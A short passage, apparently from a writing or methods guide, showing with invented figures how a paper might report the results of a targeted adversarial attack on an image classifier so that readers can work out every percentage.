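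A paper could report the invented example as follows: "We attacked 1,000 random test images, 800 of which the model had classified correctly. For each image, we chose one random target label other than the correct label and the model's prediction on the clean image. After the attack, the model gave 500 images the target label, 260 another wrong label and 240 the correct label. Of the 800 images it had originally classified correctly, 420 received the target label and 160 another wrong label." If the paper added that 70 of the 200 images the model had originally misclassified kept their old label, a reader could calculate every percentage in the example.
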